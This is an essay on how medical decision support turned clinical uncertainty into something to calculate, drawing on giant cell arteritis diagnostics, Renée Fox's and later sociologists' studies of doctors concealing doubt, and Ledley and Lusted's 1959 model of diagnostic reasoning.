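# How Medical Decision Support Turned Uncertainty into an Engineering Problem, and What Is Lost

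## What doctors are uncertain about, and what decision support does with it

Doctors often have to act before they know what is wrong with a patient or which treatment will help. One response is medical decision support, which uses tools that take facts about a patient and give a clinician a diagnosis, a risk or advice. A tool may be a points score on paper or a program on a hospital's computers. Since the 1950s, tool builders, clinical guideline committees and, later, machine-learning developers have turned much of medicine's uncertainty into something that people can code, calculate, standardise or report as a score. How well this works depends a good deal on the kind of uncertainty, and a single patient can present several kinds at once.

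### One patient, two doctors

In *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence Tools for Reducing Uncertainty in Medicine*, Alli, Hossain and colleagues describe an 85-year-old woman with a headache and a pulsating temporal artery, which runs under the skin of the temple. Two blood tests for inflammation, the erythrocyte sedimentation rate (ESR) and C-reactive protein (CRP), come back normal. One emergency doctor gives her high-dose steroids for giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that mostly affects older people. Another thinks she is unlikely to have it.

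Both have reasons. Up to 15% of patients with the form of arteritis that affects the head suffer permanent visual loss, typically before treatment begins, according to *A Clinical Probability-Based, Stepwise Algorithm for the Diagnosis of Giant Cell Arteritis*. But treatment is a course of steroids that lasts a year or more and may have substantial toxic effects, as van der Geest, Sandovici and colleagues (2020) describe in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Symptoms, Physical Signs, and Laboratory Tests*. The normal blood tests make the disease less likely but don't exclude it, since roughly 4 to 20% of patients with biopsy-proven arteritis have normal markers, according to the review *Diagnostic Challenges and Modern Therapeutic Strategies in Giant Cell Arteritis*.

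Further tests would not necessarily lead the two doctors to agree. Luqmani, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Ultrasound Compared to Biopsy of Temporal Arteries*, followed 381 patients with suspected arteritis who had both a scan and a biopsy. Biopsy detected only 39% of the patients whom the study finally classed as having the disease, while ultrasound detected 54% but gave more false alarms. Pathologists who read the same biopsies agreed only moderately, and in a UK audit that *Histopathology reporting of temporal artery biopsy specimens for giant cell arteritis* cites, experienced pathologists all agreed on the diagnosis for one image out of nine. There is also no independent standard for checking any of these results, and the final classification that Luqmani and colleagues used was based partly on the biopsy results.

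Alli and colleagues suggest that the two doctors may differ because medicine has no consensus definition of the disease, because they tolerate risk differently, or because of how the woman looks overall. These are different kinds of reasons. Lacking a definition is different from lacking a fact about the woman. Two doctors who tolerate risk differently could agree on every fact, and on the probability of arteritis, and still make different decisions because one fears blindness more and the other fears a year of steroids at 85. Only her overall appearance is clearly information about her, and both doctors may find it hard to write down.

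### Two ways of sorting the doubt

In the 1950s, the sociologist Renée Fox divided doctors' uncertainty into the doctor's own incomplete mastery, the limits of medical knowledge, and the difficulty of telling the two apart. Two later taxonomies fit the arteritis case more closely. Paul Han, William Klein and Neeraj Arora published one of them in 2011, and *Uncertainty in health care*, by Han, Babrow and colleagues, restates it. Han and his colleagues define uncertainty as a person's conscious awareness of ignorance, and sort it by the issue it concerns (scientific, practical or personal), by who is uncertain, and above all by its source.

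One source of uncertainty is *probability*, the randomness of future outcomes. If a treatment has a 20% chance of helping, nobody can yet tell whether it will help this patient. Another is *ambiguity*, when the information about the probability is itself unreliable, inadequate or imprecise, as when the chance lies somewhere between 10 and 30%. The last is *complexity*, anything that makes the information hard to take in, such as risk factors that interact. Han and colleagues note that statisticians call probability "aleatory" or first-order uncertainty, and ambiguity "epistemic" or second-order uncertainty.

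The woman's doctors face all of these. Nobody can predict whether she will lose her sight if they wait. The published figures for how often arteritis comes with normal blood tests range from 4 to 20%, an example of ambiguity. And the doctors have to combine her age, headache, pulse and two related blood tests into one conclusion.

Under this definition, uncertainty is *awareness* of ignorance, so two doctors who contradict each other are not uncertain if each is sure of their own view. Someone who compared their notes would find the disagreement, but neither doctor would report any doubt.

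Researchers have used the scheme on real conversations in memory clinics. In *Communicating uncertainties when disclosing diagnostic test results for (Alzheimer's) dementia*, they found that about half of the uncertainty doctors expressed to patients came from probability. One doctor told a man with mild cognitive impairment that people like him have about a 50% risk of dementia over the next three to four years. Another told a 48-year-old with dementia that nobody knew how fast it would develop. The researchers classified both remarks as probability, though only the first includes a number.

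Han and colleagues acknowledge that their list leaves out moral beliefs and conflicting evidence, among other things. *Navigating the uncertainty* reports a sharper criticism from Pomare and colleagues, who reviewed 94 articles. They added uncertainty about health systems and about ethics, and argued that the kinds of uncertainty overlap in practice.

The general practitioner Trisha Greenhalgh (2013) describes consultations with four primary-care patients and identifies four kinds of uncertainty: about the research evidence, the patient's story, what best to do for this particular patient, and working with others, including machines. For the 85-year-old, the evidence question is how far normal blood tests lower the odds. Her story might include a jaw ache that she attributes to her dentures. What best to do depends on how she would cope with steroids and what she wants. Working with others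 matters because the emergency doctor needs a skilled sonographer by tomorrow and must explain the reasons for treating or not treating to a specialist.

In *Uncertainty and objectivity in clinical decision making* (2016), Engebretsen, Heggen and colleagues, including Greenhalgh, apply the four kinds of uncertainty to an emergency that Heggen attended as a newly qualified nurse anaesthetist. The call was for an unconscious young man, and the doctor suspected a brain haemorrhage. On the way in, Heggen noticed a woman, probably his mother, sitting calmly over a cup of coffee. The father would not give clear answers. The young man turned out to have taken an overdose. They argue that a calculated probability of haemorrhage might have reduced some of the uncertainty about the evidence, but not the other kinds. The woman's calm is evidence too, though, and with enough data somebody could work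 out how far it should shift the probability, provided that somebody had first thought to record it.

### Uncertainty as an engineering problem

Treating uncertainty as an engineering problem means representing it as a quantity or a rule, then estimating it, reducing it or passing it on. The phrase is not meant as a criticism. All of this is already ordinary practice for arteritis.

Sargi, Ducharme-Benard and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment and comparison of probability scores to predict giant cell arteritis*, tested several tools on 200 patients referred to a Montreal clinic, 58 of whom had the disease. One tool, the giant cell arteritis probability score, uses points that a doctor can add up without a computer. At its usual cut-off it missed one of the 58, but only about half of the patients who scored above the cut-off had the disease. The Ing score, an online calculator that gives a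 percentage, missed ten at its cut-off. These scores estimate the uncertainty, while an ultrasound scan reduces it. In Montreal, ultrasound misclassified only five of the 200 patients.

That is a far better result than Luqmani and colleagues got with the same technique. Experienced specialists did the scanning in Montreal, while the earlier study had to set up a training programme as it went. The two studies also decided the final diagnosis differently. These differences probably explain part of the gap, and they show that a tool's measured accuracy depends on who uses it and how the study defines a correct diagnosis.

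Rules can deal with uncertainty without putting a number on it. The *Norwegian society of rheumatology recommendations on diagnosis and treatment* tell doctors to send anyone with suspected arteritis to a fast-track clinic or a rheumatologist within 24 hours, and not to let the diagnostic work-up delay treatment. The referral passes the uncertainty to someone better placed to resolve it, and the instruction about treatment settles what to do in the meantime. Early treatment means some patients get steroids they don't need. In the Montreal figures, doctors had already started steroids in 77 (54%) of the 142 patients who did not have arteritis. Whether that is too many depends on how one weighs needless steroids against lost sight.

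Judgement also affects the facts that people enter into a tool. Jaw claudication, which is pain in the jaw muscles on chewing, is among the strongest signs of arteritis. But van der Geest and colleagues point out that the studies they pooled did not clearly define it, and that ordinary jaw-joint pain is common in older people. Doctors may write down "jaw claudication" only when they already suspect arteritis for other reasons. If so, what looks like a raw observation is partly a conclusion, and the published strength of the sign may be inflated.

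### How a finding changes a probability

A probability is a number from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100%, for how likely something is. Some people read it as a frequency (of 100 patients like this one, 15 have the disease) and others as a degree of belief. The *prior probability* is the probability before a given finding comes in. Bayes' theorem gives the rule for revising it, and the rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not:

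posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the finding as evidence. It is the share of people with the disease who show the finding, divided by the share of people without the disease who show it. A ratio above 1 is evidence for the disease, a ratio below 1 is evidence against it, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way.

Van der Geest and colleagues provide the figures needed to interpret the 85-year-old's normal CRP. They pooled 68 studies of 14,037 patients with suspected arteritis, of whom about 30% had it, so the prior odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. CRP was normal in 12.6% of the patients with arteritis and 31.4% of those without, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.40. The posterior odds are 0.43 × 0.40 = 0.17. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, 0.17 / 1.17, or about 15%. The normal result halves the probability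 of arteritis, but many doctors would still not ignore a 15% chance.

The inputs to this calculation are less certain than the arithmetic. The likelihood ratio has a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.56, which alone gives a range of 11% to 19% for the answer. In Han's terms, this range is ambiguity about a probability. The prior matters more. The 30% figure comes from patients whom doctors already suspected of having arteritis, and most of the studies were from academic hospitals. A doctor who thinks 10% is more accurate for elderly people with headaches in an emergency department will apply the theorem just as correctly and get about 4%.

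The headache's diagnostic value depends on the starting group. Among these patients, it multiplies the odds of arteritis by only 1.33, because most of those without the disease had headaches too. Van der Geest and colleagues suggest that it adds little at this stage because doctors had already taken it into account when they referred the patients.

Multiplying the odds again by the ratio for a normal ESR, 0.51, would bring 15% down to 8%. But the ESR and the CRP both respond to inflammation, and if the two tend to rise and fall together, the second multiplication counts much of the same evidence twice. Van der Geest and colleagues could not determine whether doctors may combine their ratios in this way. An artery that has lost its pulse roughly triples the odds of arteritis, so a pulse that the doctor can still feel counts slightly against the disease, with a ratio of 0.70.

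And none of this decides whether 15% is high enough to treat.

### Three claims about uncertainty that stays

Alli and colleagues divide medical uncertainty into reducible uncertainty, which new knowledge can remove, and irreducible uncertainty, which would remain after every available fact and method had been used. They classify the two doctors' disagreement over the 85-year-old as reducible, including the part that comes from risk tolerance and the missing definition, and they expect artificial intelligence to help with this kind of uncertainty. They classify the uncertainty in predicting an individual's outcome from a group's as irreducible. About 14% of smokers develop lung cancer by age 80, but whether a particular 65-year-old smoker will do so remains uncertain. They argue that richer data can narrow the group and may reduce the problem but never eliminate it.

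"Irreducible" covers more than one claim, however, and writers on medical uncertainty often run the claims together.

One claim is that some uncertainty cannot be removed *in practice*. The doctor may have only an hour, the scanner may be in another town, or the trial that would answer the question may have excluded patients like this one. A textbook chapter by Drummond, Pliskin and colleagues uses this everyday sense when it calls some uncertainties "irreducible despite our best efforts and tests". In *A Philosophical Approach to Addressing Uncertainty*, Tonelli and Upshur (2019) make a version of the claim about decision support. They argue that tools based on decision analysis need accurate and reliable probabilities, which exist only for a limited number of common, well-studied ailments, so the tools apply to only a minority of patients. Claims of this type can go out of date if someone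 runs the missing trial or buys the scanner.

A stronger claim is that some uncertainty would remain no matter what anyone measured. The smoker's future is the standard example. *Manifestations and implications of uncertainty for improving healthcare systems* uses the word "uncertainty" only for situations that are inherently unpredictable, not for those where people merely lack information. Such uncertainty can still be measured. Nobody can predict the toss of a fair coin, but a 50% probability describes it accurately.

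The third claim is that some uncertainty is not a quantity. Tonelli and Upshur separate epistemic uncertainty (does the doctor know enough to expect this drug to do more good than harm?) from moral uncertainty about the right thing to do and from what they call metaphysical uncertainty, such as whether a person can have a disease and still be healthy. Interpretive uncertainty is doubt about how to understand a situation or what matters in it. On this view, neither moral nor interpretive uncertainty can be expressed as a percentage. In the arteritis case, the claim would be that the question "how likely is it that she has it?" has no fixed meaning as long as specialists have no agreed definition of the disease. A defender of probability can answer that one can still estimate the chance that a panel of specialists would call her condition arteritis. The dispute is then over whether that estimate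 answers the original question or replaces it with a different one.

*The Tenerife moment in health professions' education* holds that much everyday clinical work takes place where probabilities are "indeterminate". The word could mean that nobody has collected the data, that no data would settle the individual case, or that there is nothing to measure.

The claims need different evidence because each can be true without the others. The coin is unpredictable in principle, but its odds are easy to quantify. A doctor may be unsure whether the 85-year-old cares more about keeping her sight or about avoiding a year of steroids. That doubt may not be quantifiable, yet a five-minute conversation might remove it. A better scanner is relevant to the first claim but not to the third. A critic who shows that no tool can predict what will happen to this woman has not shown that 15% was the wrong figure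 to give her doctor.

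## How doctors learn to live with uncertainty, and to conceal it

The sociologist Renée Fox conducted the best-known study of how doctors come to terms with not knowing. Between 1953 and 1958, as part of a Columbia University project on medical education, she spent time among students at Cornell University Medical College as a participant observer. The students also kept diaries for the research, according to the physician Joseph Fins in the Hastings Center's *Omicron, the Legacy of Renée Fox, and the Uncertain Practice of Medicine*. Fox first reported her findings in a 1957 essay, "Training for Uncertainty", a phrase sociologists have argued over ever since. She later looked back on the study in a lecture, *The Evolution of Medical Uncertainty* (1980).

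### Four years at Cornell

Fox identified three sources of uncertainty in this fieldwork: a student's incomplete mastery of medical knowledge, the limits of that knowledge, and the difficulty of telling which of the two is to blame. One student told Fox that it is hard to be sure whether a failure is "your fault" or "the fault of the field".

The difference matters because the remedies differ. A doctor who has forgotten how often giant cell arteritis comes with normal blood tests can look it up, but after finding figures from 4 to 20%, can do little more than decide anyway. A puzzled student at the bedside may not know whether the gap is in their own knowledge or in the published evidence.

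In their first years, the students wanted general laws but found "possibilities and probabilities", according to the Hastings Center essay. One student wondered in a diary why one person catches a disease after exposure while another doesn't. Fox reports that students found uncertainty especially "disquieting" when it involved questions about suffering and death, such as when an autopsy failed to explain why the patient had died.

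By the third year, students knew more and had acquired what Fox called a "manner of certitude". They looked confident, though privately they understood better than before how much in medicine depends on the individual case. One student supposed that senior doctors could admit their ignorance, but thought that in the third year "you have to believe in the rule rather than the exception".

Fox describes several ways students coped with uncertainty. They learned more medicine, practised their skills, and got better at distinguishing their own limits from those of the field. They became more candid about doubt, but also more willing to show the confidence needed to make decisions and reassure patients. They also joked about uncertainty often, which Fox took as a sign that the strain had not gone away.

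Fox also lists the "probability-reasoning logic" of diagnosis, treatment and prognosis among the things that students gradually mastered, and one student spoke of learning "to conjure possibilities and probabilities". So doctors were using probability before computers came to medicine. The students' reasoning was probably closer to ranking the possibilities than to arithmetic, since Fox describes nobody multiplying odds. But a doctor who trained at Cornell in 1955 would not have been surprised that a normal blood test makes arteritis less likely without excluding it.

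### Bets on the research ward

From 1951 to 1954, overlapping with her first months at Cornell, Fox also observed doctors on Ward F-Second, a metabolic research ward at the Peter Bent Brigham Hospital in Boston. Its doctors did early work on the artificial kidney and performed the world's first kidney transplants. They were treating very sick people with methods that nobody yet understood well. Fox reports that they laughed and bet on a patient's diagnosis, whether a treatment would work, how a risky experiment would turn out, and even whether a patient would live or die. The Cornell students made similar jokes but never bet.

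Fox treats the betting as a way of coping with extraordinary and often tragic uncertainty, and she is probably right. But a bet is also a forecast, and the person who makes it soon finds out whether it was a good one. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had already proposed measuring how strongly people believe something by the bets they would accept. The doctors were willing to commit themselves in front of colleagues, but Fox doesn't report the odds they offered each other, so we can't tell how well they forecast.

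### What Fox thought in 1980

By 1980 Fox believed that medical uncertainty had become a public worry as well as a professional one, and that medical progress was partly responsible. Stronger treatments do more harm when they go wrong. They can also make some questions harder to answer. In childhood leukaemia, doctors could not tell a complete remission from a true cure with the tests of the time. Other dangers came from research. In 1978, the year the World Health Organization declared smallpox close to elimination, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox that had come from a laboratory on the floor below her darkroom.

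Students seemed to have changed too. Those of the 1950s had worried mainly about their own competence, while those of the 1970s talked more about harmful side effects and malpractice suits, and more often blamed medicine's uncertainties on outside forces such as economics and politics. Fox warned that the evidence for these changes was tentative.

In 2000 she observed that advances "change the content of medical uncertainty" but do not drive it away (quoted in Mackintosh and Armstrong, *Understanding and managing uncertainty in health care*, 2020). Evidence-based medicine, the movement to base care on systematically appraised research, may bring new uncertainties even for residents trained in it, according to *Evidence-based medicine, clinical uncertainty, and learning to doctor* (2001).

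Fox also criticised her own early work. Research in Belgium, and then from 1962 to 1967 in the country later called Zaire, convinced her that her American studies had been "ethnocentric and culture-bound". She had not considered that some cultures might have no concept of chance or probability. In the way of thinking she describes in Zaire, almost nothing happens by chance. People trace illness to supernatural, psychic or interpersonal causes, and explain away evidence that doesn't fit. This way of thinking doesn't allow for probability, or for uncertainty that no amount of knowledge could remove.

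That description is sweeping for such a large and varied country, and it calls for some caution. Fox's narrower admission doesn't depend on it. She had written about the particular way the Cornell students learned to live with uncertainty as though it belonged to medicine everywhere.

### Training for control, and for certainty

Other sociologists thought Fox had emphasized the wrong thing. Donald Light, who had studied psychiatrists in training, argued in 1979 that trainees mainly learn to *control* uncertainty. They find out what each supervisor wants to hear. They adopt a school of thought, which tells them what to look for and what to do about it. They also come to judge their work by whether they used the right technique, so a treatment can count as well done even if the patient gets no better. Light worried that some trainees would gain too much control and stop noticing what they didn't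 know.

He also saw why a profession would want its members to master their doubts. Professions, he argued, "depend on the public believing that they know what they are doing" (quoted in Jutel, 2021, *Uncertainty and the inconvenient facts of diagnosis*).

Paul Atkinson turned the criticism into a slogan in *Training for certainty* (1984). He took Fox as his main example of a literature that had made too much of uncertainty, and offered "training for certainty" as a corrective rather than a simple replacement. He concluded that the two attitudes can coexist because they serve different practical and theoretical interests. A surgeon may believe that every diagnosis is fallible and still treat a patient's appendicitis as a fact in order to schedule the operation.

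Much of this is already in Fox's material. The third-year student who had decided to believe in the rule was knowingly learning to be certain. Some of the difference in emphasis may come from where researchers look. A student who dwells on doubts in a diary still has to answer a teacher's question at the bedside, and could easily sound much more certain there.

Where doctors train also seems to affect how they handle uncertainty. Bochatay and Bajwa (2020), in *Learning to manage uncertainty*, observed residents, who are qualified doctors still in training, at academic medical centres in Switzerland and the United States. The Swiss residents tended to see uncertainty as something to address and control, while the American residents tended to accept it. Both groups largely adopted the attitudes of their supervisors, whose trust they had to earn before they could practise independently.

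This comparison is too small to show that the two countries differ in general, but it suggests that doctors learn from other doctors to want to control uncertainty, whether or not they use computers.

### Saying less than one knows, and more

The uncertainty doctors express to patients can differ from what they feel. The sociologist Fred Davis showed this in 1960 with a study of families whose children had paralytic polio. In the first weeks, nobody could say how much movement a child would recover. Later the doctors usually could, yet they often kept telling parents that it was too early to know. Davis called the real doubt "clinical uncertainty" and the pretended doubt "functional uncertainty", because a vague answer saved doctors the time and distress of a painful conversation. The parents found out gradually, as their child failed to improve.

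Nicholas Christakis, a physician and sociologist, names the two steps that were separated in Davis's hospital. In *Prognostication and Bioethics*, he calls a doctor's private estimate of a patient's future *foreseeing*, and telling the patient about it *foretelling*. He argues that doctors learn to avoid both, partly because prediction is difficult and often wrong. If so, some doctors are vague because they have never worked out an answer, not because they are hiding one. Yet patients do ask. Christakis and Iwashyna surveyed 697 American internists for *Attitude and Self-reported Practice Regarding Prognostication in a National Sample of Internists* and found that the typical one faced the question "How long do I have to live?" ten times a year.

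Deliberate vagueness isn't always self-serving, either. Mackintosh and Armstrong describe memory-clinic staff who keep a diagnosis open because they see that as good care.

Jay Katz, a psychiatrist who taught at Yale Law School, wrote about doctors who sound surer than they are. His article *Why Doctors Don't Disclose Uncertainty* (1984) is part of the same work as his book *The Silent World of Doctor and Patient*. Katz describes a conversation about breast cancer with a surgeon who readily agreed that nobody knew which treatment was best. Yet the surgeon had recently pressed a patient to have radical surgery and mentioned the alternatives only briefly. When Katz pointed out the contradiction, the surgeon replied that he and Katz had been talking theory.

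Katz wrote that doctors, like other people, find it hard to keep their uncertainty in view while they act on the things they are sure of, so he did not think that such doctors were simply lying. This is close to Atkinson's idea of two attitudes in one person, but Katz was asking how it harms the patient. The woman with breast cancer could not weigh a doubt that her surgeon acknowledged in theory but did not share with her.

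Patients may encourage doctors to conceal uncertainty. Gutheil, Bursztajn and Brodsky (1984), in *Malpractice Prevention Through The Sharing Of Uncertainty*, accept that anxious patients come to doctors for the reassurance of certainty. They recommend that doctors share the uncertainty anyway, to strengthen the relationship and prevent lawsuits.

In *Thriving in the face of uncertainty*, Mather, Millard and Sabroe find that doctors gave the same two reasons for concealing uncertainty over a century of medical writing. They feared for their credibility, and they believed that doubt would harm the patient. Mather and her co-authors can't tell whether the second reason is a cover for the first. The motive is plainer in a 1991 study they cite, in which one general practitioner who was at a loss carried out unnecessary examinations to save face, and another made small talk to gain time.

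What doctors say is therefore a poor guide to how uncertain they are. They may say "it's too early to say" when they already know, or "you need this operation" when they are unsure whether the patient does.

### When no diagnosis fits

Jutel thinks the word "uncertainty" can itself obscure what is happening when doctors find no diagnosis at all. A doctor choosing between two kinds of tumour is uncertain in the ordinary sense, and the uncertainty ends with the choice. But a doctor who has ruled out everything dangerous and found no name for a patient's pain may be quite sure that no available diagnosis fits. Medical journals now call this "diagnostic uncertainty" too. In a 2014 study of low back pain, Serbic and Pincus applied the term to patients who said nobody had given them a clear label or explanation, but did not ask whether these patients felt uncertain.

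Jutel compares this with what doctors wrote between the 1840s and the 1930s, when they more often attributed a missing diagnosis to the youth of medicine. Lyle Motley, a Tennessee doctor, wrote in 1923 that a physician who has examined everything and still can't make a diagnosis "has done his full duty". At the research institute James Mackenzie founded in St Andrews, general practitioners reported that only 10% of consultations produced a diagnosis, and Mackenzie called for new methods of investigating disease. By contrast, Roger Jones, editor of the *British Journal of General Practice*, complained in 2016 about phrases such as "tolerating uncertainty" and called this approach to diagnosis, at worst, "sloppy and idle".

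Jutel argues that uncertainty is a state of mind, so calling a missing diagnosis a case of uncertainty locates the problem in an individual doctor's head and deflects blame from medicine's system of categories. She calls this an "epistemic defence" and thinks most people who use it do so unwittingly.

The argument depends heavily on how uncertainty is defined. Fox's scheme allows that the field, rather than the doctor, may be at fault. Han and his colleagues define uncertainty as awareness of ignorance, so a doctor who is sure that no diagnosis fits is still uncertain about what is causing the pain. Some of the modern writers Jutel discusses do blame the diagnostic categories. Kelly and Panush estimate that as many as 25% of patients with rheumatic disease have no diagnosis that fits, and they call for more humility about what medicine knows. Jutel's case is strongest against writers like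 Jones, who conclude that the doctor should have tried harder.

Her distinction has a practical use in decision support. If a program divides all the probability among a fixed list of diseases, without an option for "none of these", its output can suggest uncertainty about which disease a patient has when no disease on the list fits.

### Doubt as a source of authority

Doctors have also used uncertainty to support their standing, as several older texts Jutel collected show. In 1847 A. H. Stevens, president of the American Medical Association, told new graduates that if medicine were a perfect science, its followers "would become mere artisans". C. L. Greene, a professor in Minnesota, treated hesitation as a mark of proper training, writing in 1910 that a quack never hesitates to make a diagnosis, while an honest physician must often make none, or only a provisional one.

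Admitting doubt in a lecture hall raised doctors above the quacks, but admitting it to a patient could lose them that patient. W. Stanley Sykes warned in 1927 that a patient who hears "I don't know" will fear the worst and "will certainly think that you don't know your job". He recommended translating the patient's symptoms into Latin, which gave "a diagnosis of sorts".

This gives doctors a motive to resist calculation whether or not it works. If medicine is too uncertain for rules, only an experienced doctor can decide, so it is convenient for doctors to believe that it is. The belief may well be true in a particular case, and researchers can check Tonelli and Upshur's version of it, that reliable probabilities exist for only a minority of patients.

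Before engineers tried to abolish uncertainty with computers, doctors both accepted it and hid it. The Cornell students learned to do both during the same four years. The research doesn't show how common the hiding was, because most of it describes a few hospitals or medical schools, or what doctors chose to publish.

Even so, it changes what decision support should be compared with. A score of 15% for the 85-year-old with a headache leaves out a great deal, but it makes explicit a doubt that her doctor might have kept private. Katz's surgeon could hurry past the alternatives because his patient had only his word for which was best. A printout that gave two operations similar odds would have made that harder, if someone had shown it to her.

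## How diagnosis was redescribed as reasoning that a computer could share

Fox's students at Cornell learned to reason with probabilities, but she doesn't describe anyone writing the method down. Robert Ledley, who had trained in dentistry and physics, and the radiologist Lee Lusted tried to write it down in *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis*, which *Science* published in July 1959. Fieschi and Gouvernet consider it the most important article on computer diagnosis from before 1960 in *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited*. Few doctors at the time knew any symbolic logic or probability theory, and most thought of a computer as a rare machine for mysterious calculations.

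Ledley and Lusted held that the reasoning in a diagnosis is "precisely analyzable". They separated it from "intangible" judgements and from decisions about values, such as how to weigh a patient's sight against a year of side effects. Their analysis used logic to find the diagnoses a patient could have, probability to rank them, and value theory to choose the treatment.

### Two symptoms and two diseases

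The logical step uses one formula:

E → (G → f)

E stands for medical knowledge, G for the patient's findings and f for the diagnosis. Each arrow means "if … then". In words, if medical knowledge is correct, then a patient with these findings has this diagnosis. The doctor starts with E and G and solves for f.

Ledley and Lusted work through an example with two unnamed symptoms and two unnamed diseases. It is easier to follow if the symptoms are a fever and a rash and the diseases are A and B. Medical knowledge then consists of four rules:

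- Everyone with B has a fever.
- Everyone with A but not B has a rash.
- Nobody with B but not A has a rash.
- Anyone with a fever or a rash has A, B or both.

Two symptoms and two diseases, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways. Rules about which symptoms occur with which diseases exclude ten of these, and the patient's symptoms then narrow down the other six.

| Symptoms | Diagnoses the rules allow | Still undecided |
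|---|---|---|
| Rash, no fever | A only | Nothing |
| Fever, no rash | B only, or both | Whether the patient also has A |
| Fever and rash | A only, or both | Whether the patient also has B |
| Neither | Neither disease | Nothing |

A patient with a rash and no fever can't have B, because everyone with B has a fever, so the patient must have A. A patient with a fever and no rash certainly has B and may also have A, because the rules allow people with both diseases to have no rash. More careful logic won't settle whether the patient has A, so the doctor needs another test or has to work with the odds.

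The answer also depends on E being complete. Ledley and Lusted thought that most diagnostic errors come from overlooking a disease, and a machine that checks every combination won't skip any disease on its list. But the fourth rule assumes that the list has no gaps, so a patient with a fever from some third disease would still get a diagnosis of A, B or both.

### From odds to treatment

Probability is used when logic leaves more than one possible diagnosis. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 of a clinic's patients have B alone, 20 have both A and B, and 30% of people with both have a fever but no rash. Six of the 20 patients with both then have these symptoms, as do all 40 with B alone. A patient with these symptoms therefore has an 87% probability (40 out of 46) of having B alone and a 13% probability of having both. If an outbreak of A raised the number of patients with both to 60,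 18 of them would have these symptoms, and the probability of having both would rise to 31% (18 out of 58).

This is Bayes' theorem in the form of a head count. Fieschi and Gouvernet explain that Ledley and Lusted treated the rate at which a disease produces given symptoms as textbook knowledge, stable and valid for every doctor. But they thought each doctor had to estimate how common the disease is and keep that estimate up to date, because it varies with place and season.

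This division of labour only partly holds, because a symptom's strength as evidence can also vary between groups of patients, as it does for headache in arteritis. If the division held completely, researchers could publish the textbook figures once and doctors anywhere could use them.

To choose a treatment, the doctor gives every possible result a value, multiplies each value by its probability and adds them up. Suppose a mild drug is worth 90 points to a patient with B alone but only 30 to one with both diseases, while a harsher drug is worth 70 and 80 respectively. In normal times the mild drug has an expected value of 82 and the harsher one 71, so the doctor gives the mild drug. During the outbreak the harsher drug has the higher expected value, 73 to 71.

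Ledley and Lusted also had an answer for a doctor who can't estimate the probabilities. They borrowed the *maximin* principle from game theory, which makes the worst case as good as possible, if necessary by choosing between treatments at random. With the values above, the doctor would give the mild drug to one patient in seven, chosen by lot. That guarantees an average of about 73 points whichever diagnosis is correct, while always giving the harsher drug guarantees only 70. Most doctors would be uncomfortable explaining this to a patient, but it meant the method could calculate an answer even when the doctor knew nothing about the odds.

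The computer can't calculate the points for each outcome. Ledley and Lusted left it to people to decide, for example, that a patient with both diseases who takes the mild drug ends up at 30 rather than 60.

### Freeing the doctor for harder judgements

They had good reason to divide the work this way, because a machine that handled the rule-based part of diagnosis would free the doctor to attend to the other judgements. They did not expect a computer to take over the doctor's duties, and warned that doctors might have more to learn, since they would also need to understand the mathematics. A doctor who no longer had to remember every possible cause of the 85-year-old's headache could spend longer asking her what a year of steroids would mean for her.

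Greene and Lea (2019), in *Digital Futures Past*, report that other supporters of medical computing in the 1950s and 1960s also expected it to ease a shortage of doctors and leave more time for human contact. Andrew Lea, a physician and historian, suggests in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Interpretive Crafts* that doctors would be more likely to use the time saved to see more patients than to spend longer with each one. Electronic health records lend his view some support, since they have increased the time clinicians spend on documentation. But a record system is not a diagnostic aid, and Ledley and Lusted hoped to free doctors' attention as well as their time.

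Forty years later, Fieschi and Gouvernet thought the three steps were still sound but found several gaps in the model. Many findings, such as blood test results, are not naturally yes or no, so someone has to choose where normal ends. A finding may also be doubtful. Patients can have several diseases at once, and this is easy to handle on paper with two diseases but much harder with hundreds.

They thought the formula's most important gap was that it takes all the findings together and leaves out how the doctor came by them. Computers in 1959 processed each job in one batch, so a program could not use the answer to one question to choose the next. Doctors do this all the time, and an early suspicion often determines what they look for next, so much of the diagnostic work is over before G is complete.

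### 195 questions

People had begun turning patients' accounts into yes-or-no answers on paper before Ledley and Lusted wrote. In 1947 the psychiatrist Keeve Brodman and a few colleagues at Cornell started work on a questionnaire called the Cornell Medical Index. Brodman describes a four-page form with 195 yes-or-no questions in simple, informal English, many of them about psychological matters. Patients took about 15 minutes to complete it.

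Brodman and Erdmann (1949), in *The Cornell Medical Index*, wanted to collect the important facts of a medical history "without expenditure of the physician's time". They reported that the form gathered information similar to that in a thorough hospital history. According to Moreira (2024), in a review of Lea's book *Digitizing Diagnosis*, a 1952 *British Medical Journal* editorial went further, claiming that the form gave a hospital doctor almost as much information about a patient's complaints and personality as a good family doctor had. A family doctor in a hurry might put little of this in a referral letter, and a tired hospital doctor might forget to ask, but the form gave every patient the same questions.

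Somebody still had to choose the questions. Moreira notes that the Index grew out of the Cornell Selectee Index, which the US military used to identify gay men. Drawing on Lea's research, Cummings reports in *Don't Mind Me* that when doctors took the health questionnaire abroad, translation problems and cultural differences made the answers less uniform and revealing than they had hoped.

Brodman then moved from collecting answers to interpreting them. The team built a computer program, the Medical Data Screen, from the answers and hospital diagnoses of 5,929 outpatients, and tested it on 2,745 others. By 1959 Brodman believed that interpreting symptoms correctly could be a process "in all aspects logical", defined fully enough for a machine to carry out. The drug company Roche decided in 1972 not to sell the program.

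Lea writes that the Index "flattened the narratively rich experiences of the patient" and that the Medical Data Screen then created "the statistical patient". A yes-or-no answer cannot record "sometimes", uncertainty about what the question means, or the story that connects one symptom to another. If the 85-year-old's jaw aches when she chews and she blames her dentures, her "yes" looks the same as the "yes" of someone with textbook jaw claudication. A designer could add a question about dentures, but every added question lengthens a form that was meant to save time.

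### What the hospital record keeps

Computer programs also drew on hospital records, which had their own ways of sorting information. In *The Multiple Bodies of the Medical Record* (1996), the physician and sociologist Marc Berg and his co-author Geoffrey Bowker examine the file of Mr. Wood, a patient with Hodgkin's disease on a Dutch cancer ward. The file contains about 120 pages of charts, laboratory print-outs, X-ray reports and notes. An oncologist new to the ward would learn a little by looking at Wood and talking to him, but she would not act without the file, which lets her follow weeks of blood counts in a few seconds.

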